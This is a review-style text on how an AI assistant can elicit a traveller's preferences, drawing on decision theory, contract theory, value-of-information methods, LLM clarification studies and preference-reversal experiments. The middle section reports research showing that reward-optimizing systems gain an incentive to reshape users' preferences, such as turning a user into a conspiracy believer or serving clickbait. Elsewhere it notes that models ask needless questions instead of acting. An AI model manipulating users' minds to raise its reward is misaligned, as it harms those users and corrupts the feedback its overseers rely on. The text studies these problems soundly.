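A menu of one hotel is worth 4 on the first list and 3 on the second. On both lists, a menu of any two hotels is worth 5 and a menu of all three is worth 6. An assistant that watched the traveller choose between menus of hotels could never tell the lists apart.

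Dekel and colleagues' solution is to put lotteries on the menus. Suppose the traveller's menu already has Hotel A and a coin toss between B and C, and somebody offers to add a coin toss between A and B. On the first list, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition, but on the second, the addition raises its value from 4.5 to 5. The traveller's response therefore rules out one of the lists. More generally, if the person's future choices between lotteries follow expected utility, essentially only one list of tastes fits, and its size measures how uncertain the person is. In a later correction with Todd Sarver, Dekel and colleagues showed that two of their three versions of the result needed stronger assumptions than they had first made.

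They also drop Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse. A traveller who asks the hotel to empty the minibar prefers a smaller menu because they don't trust their later self with the larger one.

Dekel and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether their model describes people who truly fail to foresee something. The model replaces events the person can't imagine with tastes the person can. If the traveller has every possible taste in mind, it is hard to say what remains unforeseen. Ahn and Sarver approach this by comparing the menus people choose with the choices they later make from them. If a traveller sees no value in holding the central hotel, but sometimes chooses it when it happens to be available, they have overlooked one of their future tastes. From a traveller's willingness to pay for refundable tickets, the assistant can learn how much they value being able to adapt,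 but not which trip to book once the surprise has happened.

### Updating after a discovery

Some earlier answers can stay useful when a new possibility appears. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for what to keep. Suppose a traveller thinks a flight has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 20 per cent chance of arriving late. They then learn that it could also divert to another airport, and give that a 10 per cent chance. Under the rule, the two old possibilities keep their four-to-one ratio, so their chances become 72 and 18 per cent. The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards, since ordinary updating would restore the original 80 and 20 if the traveller later ruled out a diversion.

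The person's attitude to risk among the old outcomes also stays the same. In an early version of their paper, Karni and Vierø justify this continuity by supposing that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs do not change, which is close to Lancaster's idea about characteristics. So the assistant can keep what it has learned about punctual and late arrivals, but it still has to ask how likely the traveller thinks a diversion is and how bad it would be, because the rule supplies neither number. A standard gamble could place the diversion on the old utility scale, unless the diversion is worse than the worst outcome so far, in which case the scale needs to extend below zero.

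Karni and Vierø distinguish between discovering a new outcome, a new action, and a new link between a known action and a known outcome. The first two enlarge the list of states. If a state specifies what each available flight would lead to, there are 2^2 = 4 states for two flights that can each be punctual or late. Allowing diversions raises that to 3^2 = 9, and adding a third flight instead raises it to 2^3 = 8. A new link adds no states and changes only their probabilities. The traveller might know about diversions and about the airline, but have assumed that this airline never diverts. Learning that it can divert shifts some probability to states that were already on the list with a probability of zero.

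The rule works best when the discovery gives no evidence about the old possibilities. If the traveller learns that a strike is possible, they may also suspect that unhappy staff are already delaying flights, in which case the four-to-one ratio should change. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the model so that discovering a new outcome can also rule out states the person previously thought possible.

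People may also expect to discover outcomes they can't yet imagine or describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) model someone who assigns a probability to making such a discovery and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. A traveller who dreads surprises might therefore stick to a familiar airline. An assistant could use that general attitude to choose between a familiar trip and a new one, but not to compare two specific new ones.

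### Contracts with gaps

For decades, lawyers and economists have dealt with instructions that don't cover everything that might happen. A complete contingent contract specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare it to a reward function, which gives an AI system a score for every action in every situation. They argue that people routinely fail to write either one completely, for much the same reasons. Even a simple contract like "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

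| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers can't either, so systems have unplanned side effects |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | Engineering and design cost too much |
| A court couldn't verify some conditions | Nobody knows how to make a system learn some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |

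The gap in the last row is deliberate, unlike the others. The parties could write something for every case they can foresee, but they expect to know more later and prefer to decide then. Similarly, a traveller can sensibly leave the return flight open until the meeting has a date, and this doesn't mean the interview was incomplete.

Contracts also work better than their wording suggests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either would walk around it. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed, and that a court would read the contract as requiring workers to avoid such damage. Lawyers call these unwritten obligations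 implied terms.

Implied terms are probably the best available way to handle new features, because they let an agent respond sensibly to something nobody mentioned. But they depend heavily on context. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what the robot should do if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, or if the patients believe that breaking the vase would anger the gods. They conclude that building one community's norms into a system would be as impossible as writing the complete contract, and suggest that AI systems need to be able to consult such norms. A travel assistant could reasonably infer that nobody wants a hotel that closes before their flight lands, but it has much less basis for inferring what someone thinks of in-flight phone calls.

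They also draw a lesson about partial specifications from contracts. If an employer can measure only some of what matters, strong incentives for that part can make the rest worse, as when teachers whose pay is linked to test scores teach to the test. Similarly, an assistant given an exact weight for fares and none for comfort may do worse than one given vaguer instructions about both.

### Whether foreseeing payoffs is enough

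Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that being unable to describe the future need not matter, because people care about events for what they gain or lose from them. A buyer and a seller who can't describe next year's goods can therefore write a contract about the payoffs, such as "we will trade the good that is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 4". Next year they find out which good that is and fill in its name.

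The proof has several conditions. The parties must be able to attach probabilities to their possible payoffs, and both must later learn the facts. They need a procedure that gives them a reason to report those facts truthfully, since a buyer might otherwise name a good worth 20. They must also be able to commit themselves not to renegotiate, although in the usual models the result still holds with renegotiation if both are at least slightly risk-averse. And the best contract must treat two situations alike when they differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's preferences. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin 2002) defends the same conclusion for risk-averse parties. Neither paper denies that real contracts have gaps. Maskin and Tirole criticize economists who assume that people can calculate their expected payoffs perfectly and then blame the gaps on people's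 inability to foresee events.

Some of the replies concern renegotiation and honesty. Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) considers parties who can't rule out renegotiation and have n possible trades, only one of which will turn out to be efficient. As n grows, the results of even the best long-term contract approach those of having no such contract. Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds directly to Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues' *Subgame-perfect implementation under information perturbations* (2012) examines a well-known procedure for eliciting the truth that assumes the parties share exact knowledge of the facts. They find that arbitrarily small departures from that assumption are enough to stop the procedure from producing even approximately truthful reports.

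These replies matter less for a traveller whose assistant has no interests of its own. The traveller can tell it to book whichever trip turns out to suit them best. That instruction is a contract about payoffs, and it covers every trip that will ever exist. But the assistant lacks the link between payoffs and actual trips, which Maskin and Tirole call a "deciphering key". For a trip with a new feature, the traveller may be the only source of that link, and they can't supply it until the trip appears. So even if Maskin and Tirole are right, the assistant still has to ask later.

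In a footnote to their 2001 paper, Dekel and colleagues also suggest that a list of future payoffs may be only an economist's way of describing how someone behaves. If the person doesn't have such a list in mind, it seems they can't use Maskin and Tirole's procedure.

### When the person's wishes change

So far the traveller's underlying wishes have stayed the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a person's wishes change. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant understands both instructions, but it couldn't work out which to obey by learning more about her tastes in food.

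Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions that uses a single reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can score differently under different values of θ, and the system's own actions can change θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every state of mind the person could reach. An assistant with a complete list of Alice's preferences at every moment of her life would still face this ambiguity.

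An assistant that follows a finished list in effect favours the preferences the person had at the start over any later ones, because it scores everything by them. One advantage is that the system gains nothing directly from changing the person's mind. Carroll and colleagues show how it can still go wrong. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, and by his own later judgement he loses 10 points at every step.

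Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment gives the system a reason to make people easier to please. For example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he scores the first one the system shows him at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, so he scores each later one at +100. The second cancels the initial loss, and the total score is positive from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for models in which a person can change from one state of mind to another but not back. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

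Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to offer clickbait, which reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | Those held at the end | Excuses any influence the person ends up approving of |
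| Initial | Those held at the start | Blocks changes of mind and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at each moment, on condition that the system does not alter them | Often permits only inaction |
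| Myopic | Those held now, for the next step only | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody judges to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | All of them, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, allows influence only when every version of the person would welcome it. If both the earlier and the later Alice would prefer a cheap, healthy takeaway to having no assistant, the assistant may suggest one. It may not suggest fast food, because the earlier Alice would object. When the two sets of preferences conflict on everything, the assistant can do nothing, which is safe but not very useful.

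Alice's case has reasonable arguments on both sides. She made her first request because she expected to be tempted, like the traveller with the minibar, and an assistant that gives in at the first craving makes such requests pointless. But the later Alice has to live with the diet, and she may have learned something. If her doctor has withdrawn the diagnosis, she may still want to stay healthy and have changed only her beliefs about what that requires. Obeying her would be much harder to defend if the assistant had soothed her worries because she gives higher ratings when she is content.

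The difference lies in how her mind changed, which the scores alone don't record. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. If Bob's case involved piano lessons, which he hates at first and then loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would want the system to persist.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every state of mind and how each one leads to the next. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the conflict remains even with full knowledge. Their examples are small invented cases, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real people. Repeating the interview periodically isn't a sure remedy, because a person whom the system has already changed will sincerely report the new preferences. The assistant also can't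 settle the matter by asking Alice at the outset which of her future requests to obey, because her instruction to refuse fast food already answered that question, and she later took it back.

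## How to choose the next question and when to stop

An assistant that can ask the traveller questions while booking can start from a guess about what they want, without a finished list. It can then ask only about things that could change the booking, and stop when another answer would be worth less than the trouble of giving it.

Suppose the remaining choice is between a refundable fare and the cheapest one. The assistant estimates that the traveller wants the refundable fare with probability 0.6 and the cheapest with probability 0.4.

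| | Wants refundable (0.6) | Wants cheapest (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book refundable | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Book cheapest | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

If it acts now, it should book the refundable fare, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If it asks first and gets a true answer, it has a 0.6 chance of booking the refundable fare for a value of 10 and a 0.4 chance of booking the cheapest for a value of 8. This raises the expected value to 9.2, so the question is worth 1.6.

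This difference is the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in the decision from having a question answered, before the cost of asking. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

VOI(q) = Σ_r Pr(r) × max_a EU(a | r) − max_a EU(a)

The sum is over the possible answers r to question q, and each maximum is over the available options a. EU(a) is the expected utility of option a under the assistant's current beliefs, and EU(a | r) is its expected utility after the assistant updates those beliefs on answer r.

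If the effort of answering is as bad for the traveller as losing half a point, the assistant should ask. If it were already 90 per cent sure that the traveller wanted the refundable fare, the question would be worth only 0.4 points, so it should book without asking.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) presents a system of this kind for prenatal testing. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depends heavily on how a patient feels about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors often assumed that all patients had the same utilities, so they recommended testing to all women over 35. The system starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which can come from a database of earlier patients. It asks the standard gamble question with the highest value of information, updates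 the distribution, and repeats. A conventional interview keeps adjusting the odds in a gamble about one outcome until the patient's answer changes, but this system can switch to another outcome whenever that would help the decision more.

The system stops asking questions when the expected loss falls below a threshold. The expected loss is the average difference in value to the person between their best option and the current recommendation. In the fare example it is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is also the value of the question, because a true answer removes the whole loss. No series of questions about the traveller's preferences can be worth more than 1.6.

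A question is worth much less when its answer is unreliable. If the traveller's answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the value of the fare question drops from 1.6 to 0.32. At 75 per cent the question is worth nothing, because the assistant would do no better by switching even after hearing "cheapest". Chajewska and colleagues note that people answer questions about gambles least reliably when they are close to indifferent between the options.

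The burden of answering a question is harder to estimate. Boutilier assigns each question a penalty for mental effort and time, and keeps it constant for simplicity. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, have a robot ask a question when its value exceeds a threshold, which they set to get the number of questions they want. The designer therefore chooses how many questions the robot asks, and the formula is used only to time them.

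The scale of the utilities also matters. Doubling both numbers in the "wants cheapest" column would double the value of the question to 3.2 without changing how that traveller ranks the fares. Boutilier acknowledges that averaging over different utility functions requires a common scale, and suggests that doubtful readers think of the numbers as money.

### Information that changes nothing

A popular alternative is to choose the question with the largest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the person. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log2 p, in bits. A truthful answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise.

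Suppose the traveller is equally likely to prefer leather or fabric seats, and every available flight has fabric seats. Asking which they prefer would yield one bit of information but be worth nothing, because the best booking is the same after either answer. The fare question yields only 0.97 bits but is worth 1.6 points. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would ask about the seats first.

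The two measures can also disagree about a single question. The fare question is most informative when the two answers are equally likely, but a true answer is then worth only 2 points. A true answer is worth most, about 2.7 points, when the probability that the traveller wants the refundable fare is one third. At that probability the two fares have the same expected value, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either.

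Now suppose the refundable fares sell out and the traveller still has to fly. The assistant must book the cheapest fare, which has an expected value of 4.4 whatever the traveller says. The fare question would still provide 0.97 bits of information, but its value has fallen to zero. If another airline releases a refundable fare an hour later, the question becomes worth asking again.

Asking also takes time. If the refundable fare has probability s of selling out while the assistant waits for a reply, the expected value of asking is 9.2 − 4.8s. When s exceeds one third, this is less than 7.6, so the assistant should book the refundable fare without asking.

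Information gain is still useful. It doesn't require a value for every option, and Vendrov and colleagues say it is often easier to compute, although much of what it measures has little effect on the recommendation. An assistant that will book many more trips for the same person might reasonably ask about leather seats now. The value of information could include those trips only if the assistant could predict what they would involve.

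A catalogue of a million hotels contains about 500 billion pairs, and a system can't work out the value of asking about every pair while the user waits. Vendrov and colleagues describe a shortcut that Viappiani and Boutilier found. The system starts with any two hotels and works out which hotel it would recommend after each possible answer. It replaces the original pair with those two recommendations and repeats this until the pair stops changing. If people always choose the option they prefer, no step lowers the question's value. Each step still requires searching the whole catalogue, so Vendrov and colleagues let the system invent hotels with any combination of features. The system adjusts those features to raise the question's value, then replaces each invented hotel with the most similar real one.

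### Deciding without probabilities

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 may be little more than guesses, and minimax regret doesn't use them. If the assistant books the refundable fare, its regret is 0 if the traveller wanted that fare and 8 − 4 = 4 if they wanted the cheapest. If it books the cheapest fare, its regret is 10 − 2 = 8 if the traveller wanted the refundable fare and 0 if they wanted the cheapest. The assistant books the refundable fare because its maximum regret is smaller. A true answer would reduce the maximum regret from 4 to 0, so the assistant should ask unless it is willing to risk a loss of 4. Wang and Boutilier compare several ways of choosing standard gambles to reduce maximum regret in as few questions as possible.

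Ignoring probabilities can lead to a worse choice when the assistant has good estimates of them. If only one traveller in ten wants the refundable fare, the cheapest fare has an expected value of 7.4 and the refundable fare 4.6, but minimax regret still selects the refundable fare.

Robust elicitation applies this cautious approach to the questions as well as the final choice. The system keeps a set of utility functions the person might have, and each answer removes those that don't fit. *Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues, 2020) chooses questions by how good the final recommendation will be in the worst case, measured by utility or regret. Its main application is public housing in Los Angeles County, where an estimated 58,000 people were homeless and about 22,000 housing resources were available. Officials found it hard to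 state in advance how they would trade fairness against efficiency, so the proposed system asks them to compare the outcomes of two policies. In tests with real housing data and simulated officials, it outperformed earlier methods.

Vayanos and colleagues consider both a fixed questionnaire and questions chosen one at a time. A fixed questionnaire has to include questions that turn out not to apply. If a traveller might go by plane or overnight train, it needs questions about the mode of transport, the seat and the berth, while an adaptive interview can leave out whichever of the seat and berth questions doesn't apply. But adaptive questions are difficult to plan, and Vayanos and colleagues prove that choosing the best questions is NP-hard in both settings, even with only two items to recommend.

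Removing utility functions outright also makes mistakes permanent. If the traveller misreads a question, the system may discard their true preferences. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to use probabilities, since a wrong answer then makes the true preferences less likely without excluding them.

### Looking more than one question ahead

The value of information formula assumes that the assistant will act after one answer, which can lead the assistant to stop too early. Suppose the assistant can ask only indirect questions, such as whether the traveller's plans often change and whether the traveller has ever lost money on a ticket. Each answer points to the right fare 75 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent.

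As the earlier calculation shows, one such answer is worth nothing, but two together are worth 0.6. If both favour the cheapest fare, the probability that the traveller wants the refundable one falls from 60 to about 14 per cent, and the assistant gains by switching. Suppose we subtract 0.2 for each question asked. The best plan is to ask the first, book the refundable fare if the answer favours it, and otherwise ask the second. The second question is needed only 45 per cent of the time, so the average deduction is 0.29 and the net gain is 0.31. An assistant that looks only one question ahead never asks the first, because that answer alone is not worth the deduction.

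Boutilier's solution is to treat the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters. Here the hidden part is the person's utility function. At each step the system either asks a question, which costs something and changes its beliefs, or makes a decision, which ends the process. If b stands for its current beliefs and c(q) for the cost of question q, the value of being in that position is

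V(b) = max{ max_a EU(a), max_q [ −c(q) + Σ_r Pr(r) × V(b_r) ] }

where b_r is what the system believes after answer r. (Boutilier also discounts later rewards.) The formula contains V on both sides, so the value of asking now includes the value of any questions that might follow. For the traveller with two indirect questions, acting now is worth 7.6 and asking is worth 7.91.

Solving this equation exactly is impractical because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and gambles. Boutilier approximates the values in advance by training on sampled beliefs, so the system can respond quickly during the interview.

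Wang, Liu and colleagues plan ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many sequences of questions and answers and spends most of its time on the promising ones. After each simulated answer, the system has to update its estimate of the person's preferences, which takes under a second. They score a sequence by how much it reduces uncertainty about the person's whole preference model, which is sensible if the aim is a complete ranking. For a single booking, though, this score could favor questions about details, such as leather seats, that don't affect which option is best.

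Myers and colleagues look only one question ahead, and they identify two errors in their estimates. The robot values an action by averaging how well things would go under each possible goal if it knew that goal from then on. This is too optimistic, because the robot may still be uncertain when the goals later call for different actions. The robot also assumes it will never ask another question, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues suggest that the errors partly cancel out, because a later question will be most useful when the goals call for different actions. In simulated driving, their method scored higher with fewer questions than asking at random or asking whenever uncertainty was high.

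### When no question is needed

Suppose the airline cuts the price of its refundable fare until it is also the cheapest. The assistant still doesn't know whether the traveller cares more about price or refundability, but it should book that fare either way. In research on voting with incomplete preferences, a necessary winner is an option that is best under every set of preferences that fits what is known, and a possible winner is best under at least one. The refundable fare is now a necessary winner. In the original table, both fares are possible winners and neither is a necessary winner.

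A necessary winner has zero regret in every case, so its expected loss is zero whatever the probabilities, and no question about preferences can improve the decision. Checking for a necessary winner is therefore a useful way for an assistant with unreliable probabilities to decide when to stop asking, as long as its list of possible preferences is complete.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader version of this test. For each set of preferences the person might have, the system works out which actions would be acceptable. If one action is acceptable in every case, the system should take it. If every case has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable in all of them, it should ask. If the person's constraints rule out every action, asking about preferences won't help, and the system should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.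 The traveller in *ACCORD* whose budget is too low for any flight is in this position.

Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 problems, including choosing an apartment and scheduling a meeting. Half of the problems called for action and half for a question or a change to the constraints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision 92.6 per cent of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors were on problems where it should have acted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on the same kind of problem. Both models were much better at recognizing that something was missing than at recognizing when the missing piece didn't matter.

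On half of the problems, specifying exactly what an answer had to contain raised Astra's accuracy from 92.6 to 94.6 per cent. When Li and colleagues also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible set of preferences, it rose to 97.6 per cent. A real traveller could leave many comparisons open, but each preference problem left only one, so there were only two possible rankings to check.

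### Goals and answers in ordinary language

The methods described so far need lists of possible preferences and answers. A traveller might give a reply that is on neither list, such as "My boss may still move the meeting." Language models can help by writing candidate goals in ordinary language and estimating how likely someone with each goal is to give that reply.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, do this with Bayes' rule:

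P(goal | reply) ∝ P(reply | goal) × P(goal)

To estimate P(reply | goal), they instruct a language model to play a person with that goal and measure the probability it assigns to the actual reply. Suppose the remark about the boss is, by this estimate, three times as probable from someone who wants a refundable fare as from someone who wants the cheapest. The probability that the traveller wants the refundable fare then rises from 60 to about 82 per cent. The value of asking directly falls from 1.6 to about 0.7, so the assistant should still ask only if the burden of asking is smaller than that.

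The system can add goals to its list during the conversation. Alongside the specific goals, Ma and colleagues include an "unspecified" goal, for which the model plays a person with no particular aim. If someone says "I'd like something refreshing" when the list contains only cocoa and noodles, the unspecified goal should explain the reply best, and the system then proposes more goals. It also removes goals that have become irrelevant or stayed unlikely for several rounds.

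In this system, a language model writes the next question from the conversation so far, rather than choosing the question by its value. The probabilities guide what the system does. In principle, an assistant could also use these probabilities to calculate the value of an open question. It would simulate replies from people with each goal and check which booking would be best after each reply. With ten candidate questions, twenty simulated replies to each and ten goals, it would have to score 2,000 combinations of reply and goal before asking anything.

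Ma and colleagues tested the system with a language model playing grocery shoppers with ten different profiles. They compared it with a version that acted on the full conversation without using explicit goals. When another language model graded the shopping baskets, the system with goals did better, but human raters saw no significant difference. In a simulated household, neither kind of grader found a significant difference. The system also beat a version that kept the list of goals but directly asked a language model which was most likely. So the probability calculation helped a system that relied on explicit goals, but the evidence for using explicit goals at all is weaker.

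Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply information gain to open questions for AI agents that handle retail and airline requests. After the agent takes an action, a separate language model, the clarifier, can ask the user a question. They score the question by how much more probable the user's true goal becomes once the model has seen the answer, averaged over the words or word fragments that describe the goal. Not asking scores zero, and an irrelevant exchange can score below zero. They train the clarifier on these scores, so they need to know the true goal in advance.

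Deng and colleagues report that the clarifier raised success with simulated users from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, averaged over five agents, and added 0.3 steps per task. The gains they list for the individual agents average 3.4 percentage points, less than the 3.7 they report. Success was highest with an intermediate limit on the number of questions. The goals in these tests describe only what the user wants done, so most information about a goal also helps the agent achieve it. Information gain would be a less accurate measure of a question's value with a person who has opinions about many things that don't affect the task.

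The probabilities in these methods can be unreliable, partly because they are relative to the goals on the list. If the traveller wants to take the train, but the list contains only the two fares, their probabilities still add up to 100 per cent. The unspecified goal may reveal the gap, but only if the traveller says something that the listed goals explain badly. A calculation restricted to the list also leaves out the chance that an open question such as "Does anything else matter?" will reveal an unlisted goal, which may be the best reason to ask it.

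The wording of the list can also matter. An assistant might start with equal probabilities for "wants a refundable fare" and "wants the cheapest fare". If the language model then adds "wants to be able to cancel" and the probability is spread equally over the three goals, the total probability that the traveller wants refundability rises from a half to two thirds, even though the assistant has learned nothing about the traveller.

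Small errors in a language model's estimates can also accumulate over a long reply. If the model assigns each word a 10 per cent higher probability under one goal than another, a 60-word reply multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by about 300. That would raise the probability of the refundable fare from 60 to 99.8 per cent, even if the difference reflected only the model's assumptions about how thrifty people talk. Larger models don't necessarily give better estimates. When Ma and colleagues tested the inference step alone on multiple-choice questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 identified the right goal 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter version.

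Overconfidence is especially harmful here because it makes questions look unnecessary. Suppose the assistant believes there is a 95 per cent chance that the traveller wants the refundable fare, when the true figure for such travellers is 60 per cent. The assistant then values the question at 0.2 instead of 1.6. If the burden of asking is 0.5, it books the refundable fare without asking, even though 40 per cent of such travellers want the cheapest fare.

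## Experiments on whether people have complete preferences to report

The methods described so far assume that the traveller already has an answer to every question about what they want. Answering takes effort and the traveller may make mistakes, but the system assumes their utility function already exists and can be uncovered. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have tested this assumption by asking people about the same things in different ways and checking whether the answers agree.

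### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

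| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Pairs of bets | 6 | 49 | 6 |
| Price | Lowest to sell | Highest to buy | Lowest to sell |
| Stakes | Imaginary | Imaginary | Real money |
| Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, by putting a higher price on the other bet. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated the strength of the preferences they later reversed at 3.10 on average, so they weren't indifferent between the bets. The average was 3.06 when they chose the safe bet and also priced it higher.

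Random mistakes can't explain the pattern either. Suppose a proportion p of people truly prefer the safe bet, and people make mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 to produce the answers in their three experiments, but it can never exceed 0.25.

Their explanation is that people do the two tasks differently. When pricing a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When choosing, they can compare the two bets feature by feature. In the second experiment, the size of the possible win affected prices but not choices, while the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices. People chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, and 34 per cent when it carried the smaller one.

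Asking for buying prices made reversals less common, mainly because people stopped overpricing the long shots. Utility theory also permits some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet changes how much money the person ends up with. The experiments with selling prices are therefore stronger evidence against a single utility function.

In the third experiment, people made each choice and set each price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student who repeatedly chose a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. At his final prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and buy that back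 for 400. Economists call this a money pump because the experimenter could repeat the trades and take 150 points from him each time.

The experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 participants and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused. One participant described choosing and pricing as "two different models" and said he wouldn't change them.

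In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found this pattern outside the laboratory, among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

These results are a problem for an assistant that combines answers to different kinds of question. A traveller might choose a seat with extra legroom over a small chance of a business-class upgrade, yet say they would pay more for the chance of an upgrade. If the assistant assumes the traveller has one utility function, it has to treat one of those answers as a mistake, with no good reason to choose which.

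### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw decided whether one of these answers would lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

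| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Psychologists call the first number an anchor. At a shop price of $40, the average student in the highest fifth would buy the keyboard and the average student in the lowest fifth would not. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the rare wine above the average one. They seemed to know which item in each pair they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

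Because the students may not have known enough about the products, Ariely and colleagues next used an unpleasant noise, which people could hear before pricing it. They asked some of their 132 participants whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear noises of different lengths. The average was 40 cents among those first asked about 10 cents and 60 cents among those first asked about 50 cents, and the gap did not close over nine rounds.

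In another experiment, the effect persisted when groups of six to eight students bid against each other for the chance to be paid to listen to noises. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups with different anchors did not converge. The average payment per noise was 8 cents after an anchor of 10 cents and 59 cents after an anchor of $1.

Ariely and colleagues also raised the stakes tenfold and varied the order in which 90 students priced three longer noises. The students' average prices were:

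| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer noises. But the order alone changed the price of the same noise by almost $2.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If they agree, for whatever reason, to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, they will then value the rare bottle at more than $25. Their later answers follow from the first. In an experiment with three anchors in a row, the first anchor influenced the final price more than the most recent one did.

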